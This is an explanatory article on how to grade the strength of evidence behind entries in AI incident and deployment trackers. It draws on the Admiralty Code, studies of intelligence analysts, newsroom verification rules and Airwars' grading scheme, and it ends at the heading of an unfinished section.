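# Grading evidential confidence in AI incident and deployment databases

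## What an incident or deployment record claims

AI incident databases are public collections of events in which an artificial-intelligence system harmed someone, nearly did, or is accused of having done so. AI deployment trackers list which armies, police forces, agencies or companies have or use a given AI system. For both, editors or software write entries from news stories, court filings, company statements and social-media posts, without an air-accident board's power to seize evidence. One entry may rest on a court ruling and the next on a single screenshot, yet the two can look much alike. Grading evidential confidence means labelling an entry, or each claim in it, with a judgement of how well the available evidence supports it.

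The collections are now large. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled three of them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, 6,129 of them from the OECD's monitor.

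### From event to count

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department in 2024 convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had been eating sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, and too much bromide can cause psychosis. He told his doctors that he had made the swap after consulting OpenAI's ChatGPT, and they published the case in August 2025.

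That article is a report, meaning one source document that describes an event. Gizmodo, Live Science and the Guardian then published their own reports on the case. The AI Incident Database's editors attached these four reports, and a fifth from the Times of India, to a single entry, *Incident 1166*. The entry is an incident record, meaning a tracker's own account of one event, based on one or more reports. On 13 October 2025 the database held 1,200 incident records and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

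Independent corroboration is support from a second source that does not derive from the first. The five listed reports provide none for the man's exchange with ChatGPT, which is the part that matters here. Three of the press stories retell the case report, and the Times of India piece is about doctors in Hyderabad who were warning patients against medical chatbots.

The last step is adding up the records. Incident 1166 is dated 5 August 2025, when the case report was published, because the doctors gave no admission date. A yearly total based on this field would count a 2024 poisoning in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, reports 362 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and a peak of 435 in one month from the OECD's monitor. The AI Incident Database's definition covers "alleged" harm, but the AI Index describes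 the same records as documented cases where AI systems "have caused or nearly caused harm". Our World in Data (2026), which republishes statistics for the general public, describes the series as reported incidents where AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm". The wording changes from alleged to actual harm without anyone needing to verify the incidents.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure AI systems, builds an incident index partly from the AI Incident Database. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk in industry, government, civil society and research, and found demand across all of them for estimates of which harms are growing. They also explain that a raw count cannot supply such an estimate because it combines how readily people notice and report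 a harm, how much use there was in which the harm could have occurred (exposure, the denominator of any risk rate), and how often the harm occurs per use. Going from 233 records to 362 is a 55% rise, but if AI use doubled over the same year, recorded harm per use fell.

The incident count is no steadier. According to the insurance study, press attention probably pushes the count up, while growing familiarity with AI probably pushes it down as routine failures stop making news. Underreporting is probably the dominant effect by far. The count also depends on what editors choose to investigate. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) introduces 148 records added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. At least fifteen concern Kosovo, because Atherton, who edits the database, had looked into manipulated videos around the country's election and then worked backwards through the local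 press. He warns readers against taking such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Some entries are composite narratives, which summarise a pattern, statistic or warning instead of describing one event. Mengesha and colleagues found one based on a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI. It adds one to a total, just as the record of the man with bromide poisoning does.

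### One sentence, five claims

Suppose a tracker holds this invented record: "A chatbot gave advice that injured a user." A reader takes it in as one claim. It contains at least five:

1. The event happened: someone suffered an injury.
2. AI was involved: the person did consult a chatbot.
3. AI contributed to the harm: without the advice, the injury would probably not have occurred as it did.
4. This system was the one: the chatbot was the product, and perhaps the version, that the record names.
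5. This many people were affected: one user, and not zero or forty.

The bromide case is a real counterpart to the invented record, and support for its five claims varies widely. The poisoning is beyond serious doubt, because a laboratory measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of the man's blood, against a normal maximum of 7.3. The evidence that he consulted ChatGPT is his own account, given as he recovered from psychosis. He had no obvious reason to invent it, but the doctors had no chat log and wrote that they would never know what output he received.

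The evidence that the chatbot contributed to the harm is weaker still. The man had already decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the dangers of salt, so at most the chatbot influenced his choice of substitute. When the doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, the answer included bromide without a specific health warning. Their test makes the story plausible but can't establish what happened in the man's own conversation. According to the record, ChatGPT "allegedly" suggested bromide "without safety warnings", and the doctors' test is the only visible basis for the detail about warnings. The patient named the product, and the doctors inferred from the timeline that the version was 3.5 or 4.0. The case involved one patient, but the record lists both him and "ChatGPT users" as harmed parties.

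Other records have their gaps in other places. Allmendinger and colleagues include a 2018 accident in which a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and sent twenty-four workers to hospital. Officials blamed the robot and the number of casualties is specific, but the articles do not name the robot's maker. Atherton's list has an example for nearly every weak point:

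- A deadly American strike on a primary school in Iran, where "purportedly" attaches to the AI-enabled targeting system and leaves the strike itself alone (AI involvement).
- A patient's stroke during sinus surgery, to which a named navigation system allegedly contributed (contribution).
- A humanoid robot that kicked a boy in Xinjiang, "likely" a Unitree G1 (which system).
- More than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake (how many).

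More diligence would not always close these gaps. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, distinguish facts that are merely unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover. The cause of an incident is often unrecoverable, because it depends on what would have happened had the system behaved differently. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, consider damage done by AI agents, which are systems that act on their own through software tools. To find the cause, they write, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Developers and deployers hold most of this material, and public databases seldom have it because they depend on what people choose to publish.

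Each claim needs its own evidence, but the first four form a chain. Suppose the evidence makes it 99% likely that the injury happened, 90% likely that the person used a chatbot if the injury happened, 60% likely that the advice contributed if both are true, and 90% likely that the record names the right product if all three are true. Multiplying these invented figures gives 48%, so the sentence as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true, even though each claim is more likely true than false given the ones before it. A single grade for the whole record can reflect only one of these numbers, and the reader cannot tell which.

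### "Deployed" as a claim

A deployment record is a tracker's entry saying that a given actor has or uses a given AI system. In another invented entry, "Country A has deployed an autonomous gun turret on its border," the word "deployed" could mean that the defence ministry has announced the turret, bought it, installed it, fired it at something, or let it fire with no person controlling it. Evidence for one of these seldom establishes the next. A press release is excellent evidence of an announcement but poor evidence of anything later, because the ministry and the manufacturer both gain from seeming further along than they are. A contract establishes the purchase, though the turret may still be in storage. A photograph can show that the turret was installed.

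Footage of the turret firing would show that it was used, but not whether it selected its own targets, because a remotely controlled turret looks the same from outside. There can also be good evidence for a late stage and none for an early one. For example, there may be solid video of a weapon in action but no contract, because an ally donated the weapon or a militia captured it.

The OECD's monitor has a real entry of this sort, about an AI-powered turret in a war zone. The entry's explanation, written by a language model, classes the event as an incident because the source article "reports actual deployment and combat use" and describes the turret as fighting enemy drones autonomously. The claims of use and autonomy both rest on that article, although a reporter can see a turret fire far more easily than learn who or what gave the order. For another group of AI-enabled weapons, where the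 news covered only development and funding, the monitor used the label "hazard", its term for something that could plausibly lead to harm. The two labels distinguish early stages from late ones but don't record whether a human was in control.

### Four judgements that people run together

Source reliability is how trustworthy a source is in general, judging by its record, access and interests. Claim credibility is how likely a particular claim is to be true, given everything else known. Evidential confidence is how well the available evidence supports a claim, regardless of how serious the claim is. Severity is how bad the harm was, or would be if the claim is true.

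Doctors writing in a peer-reviewed journal rank high on reliability, and that is enough to accept the blood test they report. Their standing does little to establish what ChatGPT said, as Eichenberger and colleagues acknowledge, because that part of the report rests on the patient's recollection. A tracker that graded the whole report by the journal's standing would treat that recollection as a clinical finding. A tracker can just as easily err the other way, by dismissing the docket number of a court ruling because an anonymous account with no track record posted it, even though anyone can look the number up. Military intelligence has long graded the source and the information separately, with a letter for the first and a number for the second.

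Credibility is harder to separate from evidential confidence, because both seem to describe how sure we are. The claim that some chatbot gave a user bad dietary advice last week is almost certainly true, since billions of people use chatbots. But the evidence for any one record of it may be a single anonymous post. If editors raise that record's grade because the claim is plausible in general, the database will fill with stories that fit what they already expected, and its count can no longer serve as evidence for that expectation.

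Severity is the most harmful claim to confuse with the others, because grave allegations attract attention whether or not anyone has confirmed them. The school strike is among the worst events in Atherton's list, but the AI's part in it is among the least certain. The same list includes a patent case in which a court sanctioned lawyers over AI-generated citations. Nobody died in that case, but the evidence is very strong because the court itself identified the citations. MIT's tracker lets readers sort incidents by severity, using scores that a language model assigns. A reader who sorts by severity alone will see the strike long before the citations and may mistake the ranking for one of certainty.

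### Whether two graders would agree

A grade is worth little if a second grader, given the same material, would have chosen another. Inter-rater agreement is how often separate graders give the same item the same grade, corrected for chance. The correction matters because two people who grade at random will still coincide now and then. Cohen's kappa, the commonest measure, starts from the share of items on which the graders agree, subtracts the share on which luck alone would have made them agree, and divides the result by the most it could have been:

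kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than luck, and a negative value is worse than luck.

*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of a baby's heartbeat as normal or abnormal. The first calls 6 abnormal and the second 9, and they agree on 17 of the 20, or 85%. If each had assigned labels at random but at the same rates, they would be expected to agree on "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 of the time and on "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 of the time, a total of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

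Correcting for chance agreement can drastically change a tracker's results. Suppose two editors grade 100 records as "well supported" or "poorly supported". Each marks five as poorly supported, but they choose entirely different records. They agree on 90 of the 100 records, but they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. The editors have shown no shared ability to spot weak records, which was the purpose of the grading.

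Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models label incidents. The models' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk and 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed the system, which suggests that responsibility is harder to determine from a news story. Both models come from the same company and may well make the same mistakes, so the labels' agreement with a human coder, 0.92 over 100 incidents, is more reassuring. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement among human annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people draw on their own experience when judging what counts as harm.

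Even a perfect kappa would measure only consistency. The models followed a rule that counts a harm alleged in a lawsuit, complaint or investigation as reported, so two careful readers applying it can agree that a chatbot injured someone even if a court later finds that it did not.

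## The Admiralty Code: grading source and information separately

The Admiralty Code, also called the NATO System, is a military scheme that grades intelligence with a letter and a number. The Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty developed it during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it to grade raw intelligence, such as an informant's message or an intercepted signal. One officer usually assigns the grade when the message comes in, and has only those two characters to describe the message's quality. Later, an analyst who may never have dealt with the source uses the grade to decide how much weight to give the message.

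### The two scales

The letter stands for the source's reliability and the number for the claim's credibility, meaning how likely the reported fact is to be true. American army manuals used to call the number "accuracy", which could be mistaken for how faithfully the source passed the fact on. The table condenses the definitions in Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), a proposal to rebuild the code on formal logic.

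| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed: other independent sources support it, and it fits what else is known |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubt; valid information most of the time | 2 | Probably true: no confirmation, but it fits other information |
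| C | Fairly reliable: some doubt, but valid information in the past | 3 | Possibly true: no confirmation; it agrees with some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: significant doubt, but some valid information in the past | 4 | Doubtfully true: no confirmation; possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
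| F | Cannot be judged: no basis for evaluating the source | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for evaluating the information |

NATO instructs officers that the two grades "must be considered independently of each other". Even a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth, and an honest source is sometimes deceived. If an officer bases the information's number on the source's letter, the analyst mistakes one judgement for two.

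Consider an invented message about the gun turrets of Country A: "A freighter unloaded six crated turrets at the northern port on Tuesday night." The sender is a dock worker who has reported to a foreign naval attaché for two years. The officer would grade it like this:

1. Grade the source. The officer sets the message aside and looks up the dock worker's record. Most of his earlier reports proved correct, though he twice misread a shipping label. That leaves minor doubt about his competence, so he gets a B.
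2. Grade the information. The officer now tries to forget who sent the message and compares it with everything else on file. Satellite images show the freighter at its berth on Tuesday, and the defence ministry signed a contract for turrets in the spring. Nothing else mentions the crates. The message fits but has no confirmation, so it gets a 2.
3. Put the grades together. The message goes to the analyst as B2.
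4. Regrade when something changes. If a customs clerk with no connection to the dock worker reports the same crates, the 2 becomes a 1 and the B stays as it was. A newspaper story that merely quotes the dock worker changes neither grade.

If the same message had come from an anonymous caller, the officer would have no record to consult and would grade the source F. An E would be wrong because it means the source has a history of supplying invalid information. An F means only that the source's reliability is unknown, and the caller may be very well informed. Similarly, a message gets a 5 if other evidence contradicts it and a 6 if there is nothing to compare it with. F and 6 are easy to misread because they sit at the bottom of their scales, where readers expect the worst grade. But an F source can supply accurate information. An anonymous post giving the docket number of a court ruling is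 graded F1 once someone has looked up the ruling and confirmed it.

Some of the other boundaries are blurry. Grade 4 ("doubtfully true") covers a possible event on a subject about which the officer has no other information, and grade 6 ("cannot be judged") covers a message that the officer has no basis for evaluating. An officer who receives the first report ever to come out of a remote port could defend either grade, but only grade 4 discourages an analyst. Samet (1975) questioned the top of the scale as well, asking in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* whether a 1 always implies more than a 2, since a few sources can confirm one another by repeating the same highly improbable story.

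### Whether officers keep the scales apart

Researchers have been testing the independence rule since the 1960s. *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) examined the grades that officers in two American army corps gave to reports during field exercises. Fewer than half of the reports carried any grade. Of the 695 that did, Icard counts 608, or 87%, with matching letters and numbers (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). B2 alone accounted for 518. Officers never used 21 of the 36 possible grades. When the letter and number differed, the letter was the better of the two in 75 cases and the number in 12.

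Three-quarters of the messages therefore reached their readers with the same grade, which told the readers very little about any of them. The officers were not necessarily careless. Good sources send true reports more often than bad ones, so an honest grader would also put many messages on the diagonal, and reports in an exercise may be more uniform than reports in a war. But these explanations don't easily account for the concentration at B2. In *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production*, the intelligence researchers Irwin and Mandel (2019) suggest that officers who will have to answer for their grades choose B2 because it presents the information as valuable without sounding overconfident or uncritical.

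A follow-up by Baker and Mace suggests that information is much harder to grade than its source. Officers on an intelligence course graded messages for which their instructors had already set the correct grades. The officers' grades differed from the instructors' about 15% of the time for the source and 49% of the time for the information. Baker and Mace also tried a flow diagram that led the officers through simple questions to the appropriate grade, but it made no difference.

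Samet wanted to know whether the officers or the scales were at fault. His subjects were 37 army captains near the end of a career course in military intelligence, and 21 of them had used the code in earlier work. They completed the main tasks twice, two weeks apart, with the relevant manual pages in front of them. Another twelve officers attended both sessions, but Samet excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent, so the results probably make the code look a little better than it is.

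In one task, the captains saw one half of a grade and estimated how likely each possible other half was. Ten answered as if the scales were independent, so that knowing the letter would not help them predict the number. The other 27 expected the halves to match. After a C, for example, they thought a 3 most likely and the other numbers less likely the further they were from 3. When Samet asked the captains directly whether they could judge source and information independently, 24 said no.

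### What a grade means as a probability

Samet also made the captains choose between two camps, one of which the enemy was certain to attack. They saw 100 pairs of reports, each report naming a different camp. In every pair, one report had the better letter and the other the better number, for example A3 and C1. The captains chose the camp named in the report with the better number 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one captain preferred the better letter in most pairs in both sessions.

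The same preference appeared when they put a probability on each grade. On average, they gave a report of an attack a 96% chance of being true if it was graded A1 and 14% if it was graded E5. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) about 75%, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) 38%. One step down the credibility scale lowered the probability by roughly 15 percentage points, compared with about 7 for one step down the reliability scale.

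These averages hide a lot of disagreement. Some captains took "fairly reliable" to mean a 40% chance of truth and others 80%, and "possibly true" had the same spread. An officer can therefore write C3 to mean that a message is probably wrong, and a reader can take it to mean that the message is probably right. People interpret single words no more consistently. In a 1973 study that Icard cites, they placed "improbable" anywhere from 0 to 70%. The captains agreed much more about the order of the grades. Samet found an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains' rankings of the 25 grades, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The code can therefore be used to sort messages from stronger to weaker in an order most readers would accept, but not to convey how strong any one message is.

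Some captains also contradicted themselves. In about a third of the comparisons, a captain chose one report even though the probabilities he gave to the two grades were equal or favoured the other report.

Samet proposed replacing the two grades with one number, the probability that the report is true, which the officer would choose after weighing all the evidence, including the source. Intelligence services would still record how often each source had been right, both to manage their sources and to use as a default when nothing else bears on a message. He conceded that calibration was a large difficulty. The numbers would help only if, for example, about 70% of the reports that officers marked at 70% turned out to be true, and nobody knew whether officers could achieve that. His captains favoured a single scale by 21 to 16.

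The proposal also has a logical argument behind it. If an officer has only the message and its source's record, the best estimate of the probability that the message is true is how often the source has been right, so the letter and the number must agree, as Samet pointed out. An officer who has other information must decide whether the source's record should also count as evidence when choosing the number. If it does, the number already reflects the source's reliability, and an analyst who marks down a D2 because of the D counts the same doubt twice. If it doesn't, the analyst must combine the two grades, and the code has no formula for doing so.

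Icard's logic combines the two grades into a single score. It takes the number as an initial degree of credibility, then uses the letter to strengthen or weaken it. He designed it this way because experiments such as Samet's show that officers treat credibility as the main dimension and reliability as an adjustment. The logic is therefore a good model of what officers already do, but it is weaker evidence about what they ought to do, because a widespread habit can be wrong.

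Collapsing the scales also has a drawback that Samet's proposal only partly addresses. A single 60% could describe a good source with a surprising story or a dubious source with a plausible one. An analyst who wants to improve on that 60% should look for further evidence about the event in the first case, and for someone better placed to know in the second.

### When the two grades conflict

Mixed grades such as A5 and E1 are rare in practice, but they are the reason for having a two-part code. Seventy-four Canadian and British intelligence analysts rated matching and mixed grades with no message attached, as did 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States in a second experiment. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated how accurate information with each grade was likely to be, how trustworthy and informative it was, and how likely they would be to use it.

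The source letter and the information number both affected all four ratings, and for most ratings neither had a clearly larger effect. The analysts thought an E1 somewhat more likely to be accurate than an A5, but their ratings did not differ significantly between A3 and C1, or between C5 and E3. The public's ratings did not differ significantly for any of the three pairs. Samet's captains, by contrast, relied heavily on the number. They had a concrete report of an impending attack and had to judge the event itself, which may have drawn their attention to the content.

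Trustworthiness ratings were the exception. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts favoured the better source in all three pairs, and the public did so in two. The question was about the information, but the word "trustworthy" drew attention to the source. A form that asks readers whether they trust a claim will therefore collect different answers from one that asks whether the claim is accurate, even if the evidence is identical. Accuracy ratings predicted willingness to use the information for every grade tested, from A1 to E5, and trustworthiness ratings seldom improved the prediction.

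Whether conflicting grades also make people inconsistent is unsettled. In earlier experiments with 57 analysts, those who rated the same grade twice seemed to change their answers more when its two halves disagreed. But the error measure tended to give lower scores to pairs of answers near either end of the scale, where people put A1 and E5, so matching grades looked steadier than they were. With a different measure, which slightly penalizes extreme answers, mildly mixed grades such as A3 received the most consistent ratings in both new experiments. The earlier data showed the same pattern when rescored.

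A fairer test compares grades whose average ratings fall in the middle of the scale, such as C3, where the source and information ratings match, and A5 and E1, where they conflict. In the earlier data, people were slightly more consistent on C3 than on A5 or E1, but the difference was statistically significant only for E1. This is weak support for the assumption that conflicting grades confuse people, and it gives officers little reason to avoid them.

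### How readers use a grade

A grade works only if it changes the reader's conclusion by the right amount. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) tested this with 227 Canadian graduates from an online panel, who played the role of analysts investigating graffiti. In each of six cases, they estimated how likely it was that a suspect belonged to a gang and how likely it was that he was an independent street artist. The evidence came from background checks and two informants, whose claims were graded A1, C3 or F3.

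Before seeing any case, each participant stated how likely a claim with each grade was to be accurate. The researchers then applied Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to each participant's own figures, and found that participants revised their probabilities less than the theorem required. Participants also gave different answers to cases that differed only in surface details, and their probabilities for the two explanations could add up to more than 100%, although one of the two had to be true. The vagueness of the labels can't explain why participants revised too little, because the calculation used each person's own reading of the labels.

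Karvetski and Mandel tested whether a formal technique would help. Some participants used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a Central Intelligence Agency method. The analyst lists possible explanations in columns and evidence in rows, then marks how consistent each item is with each explanation. These participants did no better than those who worked without the method.

Professional analysts can also be slow to revise their judgements. In two experiments, analysts formed a judgement and then received new information about the reliability of the sources. They were less likely to change their judgement significantly in the experiment with more sources and a five-point reliability scale than in the one with a few pieces of intelligence and a two-way rating. The volume of material may have led them to rely on mental shortcuts. But the scales also differed, so the comparison cannot show which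 difference was responsible.

A source's grade also affects how much weight people give to other sources. Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), in *Combining information from sources that vary in credibility*, had 50 students estimate the value of used cars from a standard price guide and the opinion of a friend who had inspected the car. The friend was either an ordinary driver, someone who had taken a few classes in car repair, or an expert mechanic. When the guide put a car at $350 and the friend said $700, the average estimate rose with the friend's expertise, from $449 to $525 to $592. The students behaved as if they were averaging the two values with weights that summed to a fixed total, so the guide counted for less when the friend was more expert.

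The participants were undergraduates pricing cars, and all the friends were honest. But averaging is a poor way to combine evidence that points in the same direction. If either of two independent sources alone would make a claim 70% likely, averaging them leaves it at 70%, when the second source should have raised it.

### What the code leaves out

Irwin and Mandel object to the code on several grounds. The most basic is that its definitions do not specify how often a "usually reliable" source must be right, or how much better it is than a "fairly reliable" one. Samet's spread from 40 to 80% shows the practical result of this vagueness. An officer with three previous reports from an informant cannot justify an exact percentage. A vague word avoids that false precision, but it does not make the officer any less uncertain. A range, such as 50 to 80%, would express the same caution and show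 the reader how wide the uncertainty is.

They also point out that the grade does not cover relevance. An A1 report that a port was open on Tuesday is nearly useless to someone asking what its cranes unloaded. According to Samet, the army's manual told officers to judge whether information was pertinent as a separate part of the evaluation. But only the other two judgements are recorded on the message, so a later reader sees a very strong grade and has to work out alone that the report doesn't answer their question.

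The omission of motive is more serious. The definitions mention trustworthiness, and an officer can lower the letter for a source who seems to have an agenda. But the officer cannot show that a source with a good record has an interest in this particular claim. A defence ministry might deserve a B on most subjects and a much lower grade on whether its new turret works. Karvetski and Mandel recall the informant code-named Curveball, whose invented account of Iraqi biological weapons became a significant part of the case for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. As an asylum seeker in Germany, he had a strong motive to seem well informed.

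A related complaint is that a source's letter may not change when it should. An informant who earns a B for reports on shipping keeps it when he begins to report on politics, where he may know nothing. A source can also keep a letter after losing the access that earned it, for example after the dock worker has changed jobs. Samet suggested revising each source's record continuously and, where a source reports often enough, keeping separate ratings for different subjects. Irwin and Mandel would replace the fixed scheme with guidance that depends on the context, including questions for the officer to work through, numerical estimates of accuracy, and regular reassessment as new information arrives. All of this takes time, and the code has survived partly because a busy officer can apply it in seconds.

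### Police grades and ICD 203

British police grade the source and the information separately, and add a third grade for handling, meaning who else can see the intelligence. For years they used five grades for each, in a system called 5x5x5. They later moved to 3x5x2, which grades the source as reliable, untested or not reliable and has two handling codes, one of which attaches conditions to sharing.

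The middle scale mostly records whether the source knows something directly, indirectly with corroboration, or indirectly without it. The remaining two grades are "not known" and "suspected to be false". An officer can usually establish whether an informant saw an event or heard about it from someone else, and this takes far less judgement than choosing between "probably" and "possibly" true. In the bromide case, the patient knew directly that he had consulted ChatGPT, while the newspapers knew it only through his doctors. The drawback is that an eyewitness can still lie or misremember.

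The same grade can also mean different things in different systems. For a source, E means unreliable in the NATO code, but it meant untested in the police's 5x5x5 system, which NATO grades F. When the police moved to 3x5x2, they swapped the characters, so numbers now grade the source and letters grade the information. An E without its key could therefore mean any of three things.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for American agencies' finished analysis, a later stage of the work in which an analyst has already weighed many messages and reached a judgement. The current version, from 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and, separately, to express the uncertainty of their conclusions. It ties the words for uncertainty to ranges, a kind of key that Samet's captains lacked: "likely" means 55 to 80%, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99%.

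The directive also distinguishes how likely an event is from how much confidence the analyst has in the basis for that judgement, and it forbids putting both in the same sentence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and counted 500 heads can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who has never seen the coin and suspects it may be bent might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change the estimate a lot. Similarly, an analyst who concludes from one video that Country A's turret "likely" fired under remote control should add that confidence is low, because a second camera angle might settle the question.

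Probability and confidence can be separated only up to a point. An estimate near 50% can be held with any level of confidence, but an estimate of 99% leaves almost no room for error, so "almost certain, with low confidence" is close to a contradiction. Experiments have found that both analysts and lay people treat the two as connected. The Admiralty Code's independence rule has the same problem, because it requires separate grades for source and information even though the two grades, while different in meaning, constrain each other.

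*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (the ODNI, or Office of the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the American intelligence agencies) began to test whether the directive's standards measure good reasoning. It used reasoning problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, so each has a correct solution to check a grade against. An intelligence report about a foreign port has no such solution when the analyst writes it, and often never will.

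## How newsrooms and open-source investigators verify a claim

A newsroom has to decide whether to publish a claim, whereas an intelligence officer grades a message and passes it on whatever the grade. Newsroom rules therefore mostly cover what reporters must do before publishing. An editor at an incident tracker who knows those rules can often work out how thoroughly a sentence in a news story was checked, and by whom.

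### What newsroom rules require

Under the *Statement of News Values and Principles* of the Associated Press (2024), a news agency, reporters should name their sources. They may grant anonymity only to a knowledgeable and reliable person who insists on it and offers vital information, not opinion or speculation, that they can't get any other way. The story must then describe the source as specifically as possible, for example as a senior official who took part in the discussions. The agency's standards guidance also asks reporters to explain the source's motive where relevant and to say how they obtained any leaked document.

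The agency normally requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous. It makes rare exceptions for an authoritative figure who gives a very detailed account. A police chief who speaks on the record can be the only source for a story, because readers know who made the statement and can hold the chief accountable for it. However, naming a speaker doesn't make it any more likely that they were in a position to know.

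Another rule requires an Associated Press story to credit whoever gathered or confirmed a fact when the agency's reporters did not do so themselves. *AP issues new crediting and attribution guidelines*, from the journalism institute Poynter, quotes the rule, which applies whether the source is a newspaper, website, broadcaster or blog. If an AP story says an official spoke "to" a local television station, the agency probably did not hear the official say it.

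Reporters must also try hard to reach anyone whom a story shows in a bad light, and give them reasonable time to answer. In stories about AI, this right of reply also helps reporters check claims, because the company often holds the only logs. The statement "The company did not respond to a request for comment" shows that the reporter asked, but it is not evidence for the allegation.

When the agency gets something wrong, it must promptly say so in a labeled correction. This rule covers only the agency's own errors. If a reporter accurately quotes an official who turns out to be mistaken, the agency has nothing to correct. The truth appears later in a different story, and the first article stays online unchanged. If a tracker linked to the first article in the first week, someone needs to go back and look for the later one.

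### Tracing a post to its source

Much evidence now reaches the public as a video or post from a stranger, without going through a reporter. The standard guide to handling it is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, so that such material could stand up in court. The protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis.

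Investigators collect and preserve a post before verifying it because posts disappear. Suppose an account with no history posts a video of Country A's gun turret firing at night. An investigator saves the video file, the whole page and its underlying code, and records the web address, the time and who saved them. The investigator also computes a hash, a short string derived from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. OHCHR warns that courts cannot rely on material that was collected or stored unsoundly, even if the video is genuine.

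Verification then starts with provenance, meaning where the file came from and who has handled it. The account that posted the video may have copied it, so the investigator searches for earlier copies and tries to find the person who filmed it. The inquiry ends if an older copy turns up from another country. An investigator who finds the original poster checks whether that person could have been at the border and what else they have posted.

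Investigators need to check when and where a video was filmed even if it is genuine, because genuine videos often circulate with false captions. They find the place by comparing landmarks such as ridge lines, roads and watchtowers with satellite images, and narrow down the time using the weather, the moon or the state of a half-finished building. The upload date gives only the latest date the event could have happened. The file's metadata can help, but many platforms strip it out, and anyone can edit it.

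These methods can make it nearly certain that a particular turret fired from a particular hill in March, but they cannot show whether a person pulled the trigger.

### Airwars' public grades

News organisations rarely label their stories by strength of evidence. Airwars, a non-profit group that records allegations of civilian harm in war, does label its records, and it builds them largely from news reports, social media and official statements. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) sets out how the group applies its grades in Gaza:

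| Grade for civilian harm | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | A specific belligerent accepts responsibility for the harm |
| Fair | Two or more sources give a reasonable level of reporting and attribute the harm to a belligerent |
| Weak | Too little corroboration of the harm or of the likely belligerent; a placeholder until more emerges |
| Contested | Sources make competing claims about who was responsible |
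| Discounted | Later information suggests that the original material was wrong |

The top grade, "confirmed", requires an admission from the army involved, so an incident with a dozen witnesses and clear video stays at "fair" if that army says nothing. This rule is easy to check, and two researchers would almost always agree on the result, but the grade then depends on the army's candour as well as the strength of the evidence. The grades also don't form a single scale from weak to strong evidence, since "contested" describes a disagreement in which both sides may have excellent evidence.

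Airwars labels attribution separately, under "strike status". A strike is "declared" if a belligerent acknowledges it, "likely" if at least two sources name the same belligerent, "single source claim" if only one source names a belligerent, and "contested" if sources disagree or none names anyone. Local sources in Gaza seldom name the Israeli military because they assume their readers know who is bombing, so Airwars relaxed its rule there and grades a credible incident "fair" when one source names a belligerent.

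For example, Airwars (2023) opened a record on 8 October 2023 after the Palestine Red Crescent Society reported that Israeli bombing had harmed paramedics treating the wounded. The record lists the harm as "fair" and the strike status as "single source claim". A single combined grade would have hidden that the evidence for who dropped the bomb was thinner than the evidence that people were hurt. But the exception also makes "fair" mean less in Gaza than it does elsewhere, which researchers need to know when they compare totals across wars.

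Airwars also updates its records after publication. The paramedics' record shows the date of first publication and the last update, in December 2024. Casualties appear as a range based on the latest figure from each source, so a newspaper that first reports five deaths and then ten counts as one source reporting ten. Where civilian status is disputed, the minimum is zero. Researchers can file a claim that has not held up under "Discounted", so that anyone who remembers the original story can find out what happened to it.

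The written definitions require two or more sources but do not define when two sources are independent, which is the harder part of the two-source rule.

### Why a copy is not a second source

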